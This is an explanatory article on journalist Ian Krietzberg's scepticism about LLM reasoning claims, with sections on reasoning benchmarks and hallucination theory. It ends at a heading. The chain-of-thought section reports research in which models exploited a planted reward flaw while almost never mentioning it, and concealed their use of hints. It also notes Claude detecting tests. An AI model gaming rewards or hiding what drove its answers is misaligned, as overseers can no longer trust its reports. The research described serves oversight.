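# Ian Krietzberg on the limits of large language models and claims of reasoning

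## Krietzberg's reporting and the claims it questions

Ian Krietzberg is a journalist who covers artificial intelligence for Puck, an American subscription news company, and writes its newsletter The Hidden Layer. Much of his work is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the gap between what they do and what the companies selling them claim. He has doubted that the models reason as people do, that their test scores show the abilities they seem to show, and that improving them further will produce a machine with general intelligence.

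Krietzberg covered general and business news before AI. He edited his student newspaper until May 2022 and has written for CNBC, Patch and the financial news site TheStreet. By July 2024 he had moved to The Deep View, a daily AI newsletter, which ran his byline on four consecutive days that month, once above the words "Another dose of AI hype". He was its editor-in-chief and podcast host until May 2025. The following month he joined Puck as its first AI correspondent, and he describes his job there as "sussing out what's real in a world of synthetic hype".

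### The terms in dispute

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. Its developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually did. To produce an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model with only this training will continue a question as readily as answer it, so developers train it further, adjusting the numbers to favour the kinds of answer that people rate highly. Since 2024 companies have also sold what the industry calls reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer,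 though the name does not establish whether they reason.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In SWE-bench, for example, a model writes repairs for faults that users reported in open-source software, and automatic tests check whether each repair works. A score of 70% means that 70% of the repairs passed, not that the model could do 70% of a programmer's job.

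Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) describe it as a hypothetical stage at which a machine matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task, and add that researchers have no consensus on what would qualify. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*. A system that did most paid work but failed at some simple thing any child can do would meet OpenAI's definition but not IBM's. So when somebody calls a product a step towards AGI, it is fair to ask which definition they mean.

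### "Slaughterhouse GPT-5"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. The company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), called it "a significant leap in intelligence" over all its earlier models. At the press briefing, chief executive Sam Altman called it a "significant step along the path to A.G.I." Krietzberg disputed both descriptions the same day in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, published in Puck. GPT-5 looked to him like an incremental update, and he described AGI as "an entirely hypothetical technology" that might never be achieved.

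The article is milder than its title. Krietzberg called GPT-5 a pretty impressive upgrade. He reported its score of 74.9% on SWE-bench and thought the gain might help OpenAI compete with Anthropic, whose Claude models had a better reputation among programmers. At the briefing, an OpenAI researcher produced a "seemingly functional" web application from a two-paragraph prompt in less than a minute. GPT-5 also hallucinated less, presenting fewer false statements as fact, though Krietzberg noted that the evidence for this came from OpenAI's internal evaluations. Other comparisons were less favorable to GPT-5. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept a significant lead on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and models find hard. GPT-5's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was 400,000 tokens, compared with a million for the older GPT-4.1.

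Krietzberg reported that GPT-5 differed from its predecessors mainly in how it was built. A fast model handles ordinary questions, a reasoning model handles harder ones, and a router chooses between them for each prompt. Krietzberg asked OpenAI whether the improvements came from a new architecture or from engineering around the model, and the company did not clarify. The answer matters because Altman's boldest claim was about future progress. He saw "orders of magnitude more gains in front of us" with more computing power, better data and better training environments. If GPT-5's gains came largely from routing, they are poor evidence for that forecast. Krietzberg did not pursue this inference, but he did point out that Altman made the forecast while needing to spend on computing power at "an eye-watering rate".

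Krietzberg sought outside opinions from David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, and John Licato, who directs a laboratory on machine and human reasoning at the University of South Florida. Bader told him that improvements were slowing down, called the coding gains "low-hanging fruit", and said he tended to discount promises of less deception and fewer hallucinations as possible marketing. He also said that testing before release rarely captures a model's full behaviour, and that it takes millions of users to find the limits. Licato had expected much better video processing or some integration with hardware, and thought the model did not deserve its version number. "This is GPT-4.2," he said. But he also told Krietzberg that science ordinarily advances this way, through minor changes that accumulate until somebody calls them a major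 release.

Licato's remarks are in tension, and Krietzberg did not quite reconcile them. If a major release combines many minor ones, the size of the latest improvement is weak evidence of the overall rate of progress. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and anyone who had used them all would naturally find GPT-5 a modest change. In the SWE-bench results Krietzberg reported, o1, a model from 2024, scored 48.9%, and o3, which OpenAI announced that December, scored 71.7%. GPT-5 therefore scored about three points higher than o3 and 26 higher than o1. The figures are all OpenAI's and the test conditions may have differed somewhat, but on this benchmark "incremental" describes only the gain over o3, not the gain over the whole year. Krietzberg also mentioned reports that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. His argument needs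 that comparison, but he gave no measurement for it.

Krietzberg concluded that many of the most important product advances to come would concern prosaic matters such as user interface and customer experience. GPT-5, for example, let people choose a personality for the chatbot and colours for their chats. He credited OpenAI with real innovations in chain-of-thought reasoning and other techniques, but denied that they made a significant step towards AGI. The denial contradicts Altman's claim in almost the same words. It also appears in the middle of a paragraph that paraphrases Bader, so it is hard to tell whose view it is. Bader's quoted words are more careful. He called the advances "engineering achievements within the current paradigm" and said they were no evidence of an imminent leap. One can accept that and still think GPT-5 was a small step towards AGI. To rule that out, Bader or Krietzberg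 would have to explain what a step towards AGI would look like, but neither they nor Altman did.

### Earlier articles on the same pattern

Krietzberg spelled out his method eight months earlier in *OpenAI unveils powerful new model*, an article in The Deep View about the announcement of o3, the successor to OpenAI's first reasoning model. He began by warning that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about how it built the model and that outsiders had verified little of what the company presented. The scores were still striking. On a collection of extremely hard math problems, for instance, o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 25.2%. Krietzberg thought OpenAI had very likely trained the model on the benchmarks, in which case a high score might not indicate much.

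He then argued in OpenAI's favour that earlier models had probably trained on the same benchmarks, so the difference between the old and new scores was still informative. This holds only if the models had roughly equal exposure to the test material, which nobody outside OpenAI could check, but it is better than simply discarding the scores. He therefore allowed that o3 seemed "a significant increase in the realm of the possible", though he thought it highly unlikely that the gain would extend to everything the model did. However, he was not always careful about who ran the test. In the GPT-5 article, he identified the hallucination results as OpenAI's own but printed the SWE-bench score, which was also OpenAI's own, without a caveat.

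ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, did independently verify one of the o3 results, a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% when the model used 172 times as much computing power. Krietzberg objected that OpenAI had trained the model on the benchmark, which is partly right. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, explained in a statement reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2024) that o3 had trained on the public training set but took the test on a separate, semi-private one. The practice puzzles could teach the model what sort of problem to expect, but how much they helped was unknown, since ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without the practice. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and observed that OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. Krietzberg did report that Chollet considered o3 a genuine breakthrough,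 but not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

The o3 article is weakest where it turns from the evidence to the company's motives. Krietzberg wrote that OpenAI cares about money and not about AGI, so it will release o3 if the model is not really dangerous and will probably release it even if it is. He may be right, but because he expected a release in both cases, he could not learn anything about the model from its release.

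Krietzberg had already covered a stranger claim at TheStreet. In March 2024 Alex Albert, an engineer at Anthropic, described a test of its new Claude 3 in which staff hid one sentence about pizza toppings in a mass of unrelated documents to see whether the model could retrieve it. Albert wrote that Claude "seemed to suspect" a test. Krietzberg reported this under the headline "No, Elon Musk, AI self-awareness is not 'inevitable'". The behaviour recurred in a later Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. Fortune (2025) reported nineteen months later that this model could tell when people were testing it, and that the software company Cognition had found it taking notes for its own use and checking its work as it went. These reports don't refute the headline, since a program might detect signs of a test, such as an out-of-place sentence about pizza, without being aware of anything. Still, a reader who dismissed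 Albert's observation because of the headline would have missed a real behaviour.

The same distrust of grand language appears in April 2025, when Krietzberg placed the line "under the hood, it's still just next-token prediction" above the issue *OpenAI releases 'smartest and most capable models to date'*. He put the line in quotation marks, so the words are someone else's, and the speaker apparently meant them as praise, since the sentence begins "The magic is".

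### Whom he asks, and when

Bader and Licato were useful sources on GPT-5 because they worked outside the company selling it. But a reporter who chooses two experts can also choose the verdict, even without being dishonest, and Krietzberg had reason to know roughly what he would hear. He had interviewed Bader for TheStreet in March 2024 about a government-commissioned report on AI dangers, and quoted him as finding "a lot of hype" in it, along with real threats. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, appears in TheStreet in 2024, in the o3 article, and again in an interview that Krietzberg announced five days after the GPT-5 launch. In TheStreet, Marcus said that the AI bubble could burst within a year. It did not, and Krietzberg's GPT-5 article reported that shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had reached a new high for the year. Marcus could still be right about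 the models.

Krietzberg interviews people who build these systems, including a cognitive scientist at Amazon's AGI laboratory, whom he spoke to two weeks after GPT-5 came out. But in "Slaughterhouse GPT-5", Altman is the only person who speaks in favor of the model. Krietzberg mentions that it particularly impressed people who tried it before release, and quotes none of them.

Krietzberg's choice of sources probably made very little difference to the finding about the size of the step to GPT-5. The AI blogger thezvi thought that people were underrating the model, but in *GPT-5* he agreed with the two sceptical professors that the jump from GPT-4o and o3 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that OpenAI had overhyped it. Another pair of professors might well have given a different answer on whether GPT-5 was a step towards AGI, because that depends on how one defines AGI.

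The timing is a more serious difficulty. Krietzberg asked Bader for a first impression on the day of release, and part of Licato's complaint was about the presenters, who seemed underprepared, rather than the model. Within days Fortune (2025) was describing a revolt among customers. Users missed the older models, and developers complained of worse performance, which many of them blamed on the router. Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quoted two days after the launch, explained that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best model available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the switch might come in the middle of a conversation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5 first at its highest setting but below GPT-4.1 at its lowest. People who disagreed about GPT-5 that week may therefore have been judging different models.

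Krietzberg avoided the worst of this because he relied on scores and interviews rather than an afternoon of his own testing. But although he described the router, he could not report how it behaved in use, which turned out to be the main issue with the launch. Bader's warning that only millions of users can find a model's limits is an equally good reason to distrust a company's demonstration and a professor's first impression.

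### Whether his view has moved

Krietzberg's position hardly changed between the end of 2024 and August 2025. He calls AGI "hypothetical" in the o3 article and "entirely hypothetical" in the one on GPT-5, and in both he grants that the new model is better but refuses to conclude much from it. His tone did soften. In 2024 he was suspicious of the scores and the company's motives, but in 2025 he took the coding score at face value and complained mainly that progress had slowed. In September 2025 he wrote "Dawn of the Self-Building A.I.", about a start-up called Aloe. The summary that accompanies the article describes Aloe's system as "seemingly capable of building, vetting, and using tools" to answer questions more reliably. This is a warmer reception than he gave OpenAI, though still qualified by "seemingly".

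Krietzberg was still Puck's AI correspondent in 2026, when he took part in a session on AI and personal finance at a conference in San Francisco, according to the organiser's page about him, HumanX's *Ian Krietzberg*. Most of The Hidden Layer is behind Puck's paywall, and his free articles on what language models can do date from 2024 and 2025. It is not publicly known whether newer models have changed his mind.

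## Whether "reasoning" models reason

Krietzberg credited OpenAI with real innovations in chain-of-thought reasoning. The main one was a way of training.

### How a reasoning model is made

An ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard. A model that first writes out intermediate steps can do more computation before answering, because each step becomes part of the text it reads to produce the next token. By 2022, researchers had found that simply showing a model worked steps, or asking for them, improved its arithmetic.

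OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, noted that OpenAI had trained it specifically for chain of thought and hid the resulting "reasoning tokens" from users. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast with three of the researchers, likened the method to the one behind the Go program AlphaGo. That method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well.

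OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes, say, sixteen solutions to one mathematics problem. A simple program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 or 0. The trainers then subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation. If four of the sixteen are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right solution counts for +1.73 and a wrong one for −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right solutions and lowers it for the others, in proportion to those figures. DeepSeek's first model of this kind went from 15.6% to 71% on the AIME, a hard American school competition, without any worked solutions to imitate at this stage. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to go back and check earlier steps, which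 nobody had specifically rewarded. The reward depended on the final answer and the layout, not on whether the steps in between were sound or honest.

Such a model can also use more computing power on a question after training, which is called test-time compute, and it tends to write longer chains for harder questions. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems, while o1 solved 74% in one attempt and 83% when the company took the most common answer out of 64. With a thousand attempts and a second program to rank them, o1 reached 93%. Breunig (2025), in *What exactly are "reasoning" and "thinking" models?*, put the gain over GPT-4o at six times in competition mathematics and eight times in coding. A program can check the answers in both subjects, and according to the podcast's introduction, o1 was better at mathematics than at writing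 essays.

### What the word covers

Somebody who asks whether a model reasons may be asking about correctness, generality or faithfulness. Correctness is whether its answers are right on problems it has not seen before. Generality is whether its method still works when the problem is longer, stranger or worded to mislead. Faithfulness is whether the steps it shows are the ones that produced the answer. It is easy to have one of these without another. A pocket calculator gives correct answers to sums nobody has ever typed into it, but shows no steps. A student who finds the answer at the back of the book and then makes up some working has a correct answer but unfaithful steps.

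Krietzberg's article on o3 is mainly about correctness, since if the model had been trained on the benchmarks, the problems would not have been new to it. He also doubted that the gain would extend to everything the model did, which is a question of generality. The line he placed above a later newsletter, that it is "still just next-token prediction", is not relevant to any of the three. It describes how a model produces text, and a model can produce a correct proof one token at a time just as it can produce nonsense.

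### School mathematics with the numbers changed

In October 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, which became the standard citation for the view that language models do not reason. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems, into templates with variable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. They reasoned that a model that had learned the method should do equally well on all the versions.

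The researchers tested 25 models. Most were small and freely downloadable, and four were from OpenAI. Average accuracy was 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points lower on the altered questions than on the originals. Changing the names lowered accuracy only a little, and changing the numbers lowered it more. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added clauses to the questions, steeply for the small models and hardly at all for o1-preview, the early version of o1.

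The most striking result came from adding an irrelevant clause to a math problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by as much as 65 points for one small model, and by 17.5 for o1-preview, which did best. Showing a model eight worked solutions to the same question without the clause helped little.

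Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning" and instead replicate steps from their training data. Marcus, the critic whom Krietzberg often interviews, made the claim without qualification. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he called the failures "too broad and systematic" to dismiss as individual errors and said they confirmed what he had argued since 1998.

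The paper's evidence is uneven. It found that scores varied from one 100-question version of the test to another, by more than 12 points for one Google model and about 15 for one from Microsoft. But a student who knew the method perfectly and slipped at random on one question in five would average 80%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and over 50 such tests the best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart. Variation of this size therefore does not distinguish a pattern-matcher from a careless reasoner. The drop in the average is better evidence of memorised questions, but it was a negligible 0.3 points for GPT-4o.

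The kiwi error is harder to dismiss. One possible explanation is that school problems rarely include irrelevant information, so a model (or a child) that has done thousands of them will treat every number as relevant. Andrew Mayne, a writer who used to work at OpenAI, reported that same month that a short warning about distractors was enough to correct the kiwi answer. This suggests the models could do the arithmetic but misjudged the question. Still, judging what matters in a question is a large part of reasoning, and everyday problems rarely come with such warnings.

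The models tested date from 2024, and the best of them already lost the least accuracy. Retests on newer models have mostly been informal, and there seems to be no full published rerun of the irrelevant-clause test. The 65-point drop came from one small model two years ago, though people still cite it as if it described language models in general.

### Puzzles that get harder

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), focused on reasoning models. It used four puzzles that could be made harder step by step without changing the rules. This tests generality more directly than rewording a school problem does.

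The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, largest at the bottom, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of discs. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to the target peg, then the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The total is 2^n − 1, so three discs take 7 moves, seven take 127, and ten take 1,023.

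On easy puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the paper calls a "complete accuracy collapse". As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

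The paper spread through the industry within days. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) answered "Sure, up to a point" to the question of whether such models can reason, and mentioned several rebuttals. The most widely shared was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who listed the chatbot Claude as a co-author and later said he had meant it as a joke. The rebuttal contains mistakes, but some of its objections are serious.

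Lawsen argued that the models ran out of tokens. Apple asked them to write out every move, and some answers included a statement that the model was stopping to keep the answer short. The arithmetic only partly supports him. At roughly ten tokens a move, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens, or 20,000 if the model writes everything twice. The limit was 64,000, so it becomes a problem at twelve or thirteen discs. But Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), read the charts as showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved seven discs a little under 80% of the time and almost never solved eight, which takes 255 moves and is well within the limit.

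Apple counted an answer as wrong if any move was wrong, so even rare slips would lower accuracy on longer puzzles. A model that completes 127 moves 80% of the time is getting about 99.8% of its moves right. At that rate it should complete 255 moves 64% of the time and 1,023 moves about 17% of the time. Accuracy actually fell much more steeply, so small slips alone don't explain the drop. Something in the models' behaviour changed at around eight discs, and their shrinking chains of thought suggest that they gave up on writing the moves out. The experiment doesn't show whether they were unable to continue or had learned in training not to produce enormous lists.

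Lawsen's objection to another of the puzzles, River Crossing, is decisive for the larger versions. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of passengers, and Apple marked the models as failing on those too, so those zeros are meaningless. But Claude also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, while it was almost perfect at 31 moves of Hanoi. Difficulty in Apple's sense evidently doesn't fully explain the results. Solutions to Hanoi are common online and solutions to larger river crossings are rare, so this comparison is probably the best evidence in the paper that the models relied on what they had seen in training.

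The ban on tools is a separate issue. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves fifteen discs, and they wrote one correctly, as anybody who needed 32,767 moves would do. A sceptic can answer that the program, too, is in every textbook, and that the models Apple tested failed even when given the method. That is fair, but their failure shows poor execution of a long procedure, which people are bad at too. Apple did not test any people, so nobody knows how many could write 1,023 moves without a mistake. In an essay replying to seven such objections, Marcus said that we are entitled to expect more of machines than of ourselves. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but most people would fail it as a test of reasoning. Willison (2025), linking to *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the study was a more thorough version of the trick questions that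 people had long used to expose failings in language models.

### Whether the written steps are the real ones

*The Illusion of Thinking* treats the chain of thought as a record of how the model worked. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the reward depends on the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

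"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. In some versions the hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and in others it appeared in what looked like the file's metadata. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Otherwise, the models generally argued for the new answer as though they had worked it out. Claude's unfaithful chains were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

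Chen and colleagues then tested whether more reinforcement learning would increase disclosure. It did at first, but disclosure levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. They also trained models in settings with a deliberate flaw that rewarded them for picking a certain wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

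However, the hints were easy to use, and a model can copy an answer without writing out any steps. When a model can't solve a problem without writing things down, at least some of the reasoning has to happen in the text. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of what a model did on hard problems than on easy ones, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing else influenced the result. An answer can still be correct when the chain of thought leaves out something that influenced it. People are also poor at reporting what influenced them, and we don't usually conclude that they can't reason.

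### Proofs that were not there to copy

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced results that bear directly on the Apple hypothesis. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, both found by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had both proofs checked in Lean, a language in which a small program verifies that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones and rejects steps that only sound right. Experts were still reviewing a third result, in quantum physics.

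Waves can focus to great intensity at a point, but in 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that they cannot stay focused for long, so the focusing is far milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. Two other central problems follow from this local smoothing conjecture. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians had settled local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the other two problems. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* on the Chinese news site DoNews, the key was a new auxiliary differential equation that the model constructed. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the Lean version a day later.

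The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but under the hypothesis there is some constant c greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent that grows like n·log log n/√(log n). The fraction log log n/√(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so for any c, the exponent eventually drops below cn. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler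 proofs within days.

A formal check only covers the statement someone entered, which might not be the one intended. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the statement for this result and found it correct. He also calculated that the algorithm remains an exhaustive search until the formula has about 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. The algorithm won't help anyone solve a practical problem faster, but that hardly matters to the question of whether the model reasoned.

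These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat reasoning they saw in training, because no proof of either result existed before. Most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and hundreds of papers assumed it, so a model that repeated its training text would have wrongly answered that 3-SAT was hard. Blind guessing with Lean as a filter can't explain the success either, because Lean only rejects bad proofs, and there are far too many possible proofs to find a good one by chance.

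A weaker claim still holds, that the models recombine steps that are each already known. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, a specialist, discusses another of OpenAI's proofs, which settled a problem he had left open in 2016. The proof starts where his paper stopped and overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques that he thought specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew "in some collective fashion". But most human proofs also recombine known steps, so if doing that to prove something new isn't reasoning, very few mathematicians reason. The Apple hypothesis may still have been right about the models Apple tested, but it was never true of language models in general.

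A proof shows that a model can do something once, but not how reliably it can do it. OpenAI released an earlier batch of results on 6 October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems with results out of about 4,000 attempted, or 9%, compared with 45% in a previous OpenAI announcement. Some of the 372 were only special cases. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) also cautioned, the day after the release, that the model had solved under a tenth of its problems. A person who settled one in eleven major open problems would be the greatest mathematician who ever lived, so the low rate is not a sign of weakness. But within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, so someone has to read the other proofs to find out whether they are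 right.

Most questions that people ask a chatbot can't be checked with a tool like Lean. A model that can prove a conjecture may still make a simple counting mistake in somebody's accounts, and neither the proof nor a confident chain of thought will reveal it. The proofs also don't settle whether a chain of thought is faithful to how the model reached its answer, because Lean checks only the finished argument. OpenAI has disclosed little about how its model found the proofs. Leech and colleagues found that only ten results in the October batch came with a summary of the model's attempts, and they objected to OpenAI's calling these summaries "reasoning traces". Yuen read the one for his own problem and found it "interesting but opaque".

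## What hallucinations and benchmark scores show

Without a proof checker, anyone deciding how far to trust a chatbot needs rougher evidence, such as how often it makes things up and how it scores on tests. Krietzberg has covered both. In March 2025 he titled an issue of The Deep View "A crisis of hallucination", about ChatGPT falsely telling a father that he had killed two of his sons. Such a case shows how much harm hallucinations can do, but not how common they are. The next month, in a headline about Meta's Llama 4 model, he acknowledged that the company had new training techniques but added, "The difference is minimal". In his article on o3 he went further and suspected OpenAI of training on the tests.

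On his Bluesky page, Krietzberg also shared another person's January 2025 post objecting to the word "hallucination". According to the post, the word suggests abnormal perception, but a chatbot perceives nothing and its wrong answers aren't abnormal: "all the chatbot answers are 'hallucinations,' but some happen to be right". Sharing the post doesn't show that Krietzberg agrees with it.

### Two explanations

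Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found no single definition of "hallucination" in the literature. Some theoretical work defines it without reference to truth. In one standard framework, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, so a true statement can count as a hallucination, while a falsehood copied from Wikipedia can't. For chatbot users, the meaning that matters is the ordinary one, a false statement presented as fact.

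The shared post briefly states the view that hallucination follows from how language models are built. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, call it a structural outcome of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all these models. They argue that the transformer has to produce fluent text without any grounding in the world. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, likewise says that hallucinations persist, even in chatbots that can search the web, because the models work by predicting likely words.

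A model writes correct and incorrect sentences by the same procedure, but "happen to be right" wrongly suggests that the correct ones are luck. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that somebody guessing birthdays at random would be right about once in 365 tries, whereas large models seldom get Einstein's wrong. The paper also reprints a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. Before the later stage of its training, the probability the model assigned to an answer closely matched how often such answers were correct. The model therefore had usable information about which of its answers were likely to be wrong. An explanation of hallucination has to account for why models so often answer even when the answer is likely to be wrong.

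Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech, give an explanation in two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the initial stage of training on a large body of text. They prove that producing true statements is, in a precise sense, harder than recognising them. Suppose a developer trains a model on true statements only. One can turn it into a classifier by accepting as true any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability, and then test the classifier on a mixture, half true statements and half random plausible falsehoods. The proof shows that

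error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the cutoff. The ratio is tiny for birthdays, because every person has 364 wrong ones. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small too, since a model whose probabilities were too high or too low overall could improve its training score simply by rescaling them. If a birthday appears nowhere in the data, the classifier can only toss a coin. Its error rate is then about a half, so the model's error rate in writing is close to one.

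Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how often this will happen. For a birdwatcher, the share of sightings that are of species seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only ones about that person, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem subtracts some corrections, which come to about one percentage point for a billion examples and δ of zero. An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), covered the same kind of fact but left out questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

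Any system that fits its probabilities to a body of text would make such errors, even if it weren't a transformer and didn't predict one word at a time. This counts against blaming the transformer in particular. The theorem covers only facts with no pattern behind them, and other errors have other causes. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned two or three in ten trials. It processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and counted one. Writing out steps can fix a mistake like this, but it can't supply a birthday that wasn't in the training data.

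### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The second part of their explanation is that the usual tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some credit, but may still score "I don't know" below an answer containing errors.

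Suppose a model has 60% confidence in an answer. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, guessing scores 0.6 points on average, so the model should guess. It should guess even at 5% confidence. If each error instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" scores better. With that penalty, guessing raises the expected score only above 75% confidence. In general, a penalty of t/(1−t) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) They propose adding such penalties to the mainstream benchmarks and stating them in the instructions, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every prominent leaderboard rewards guessing.

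The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that benchmarks are the main reason hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues didn't test whether models trained under different scoring rules hallucinated less. The theory is also convenient for a company, because it puts much of the blame on other people's tests, although companies choose how to train their own models. Still, the same incentive can exist in training, as it did for R1, which received no more reward for answering "I don't know" than for a wrong answer.

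If this explanation is right, companies can reduce hallucinations a good deal without eliminating them. The claim that they are inevitable is false if taken literally, because a program that looked up answers in a small database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be nearly useless. A more useful model has to answer when it is fairly sure, so it will sometimes be wrong. Even if its confidence estimates were perfectly accurate and it answered only when they were above 75%, up to a quarter of its answers could be false. Raising the threshold to 90% would lower that limit to a tenth, but the model would also decline more questions it would have answered correctly. Search can supply missing facts, but it doesn't help with miscounting, and when a search finds nothing, the model still has to either guess or say it doesn't know.

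### The published rates

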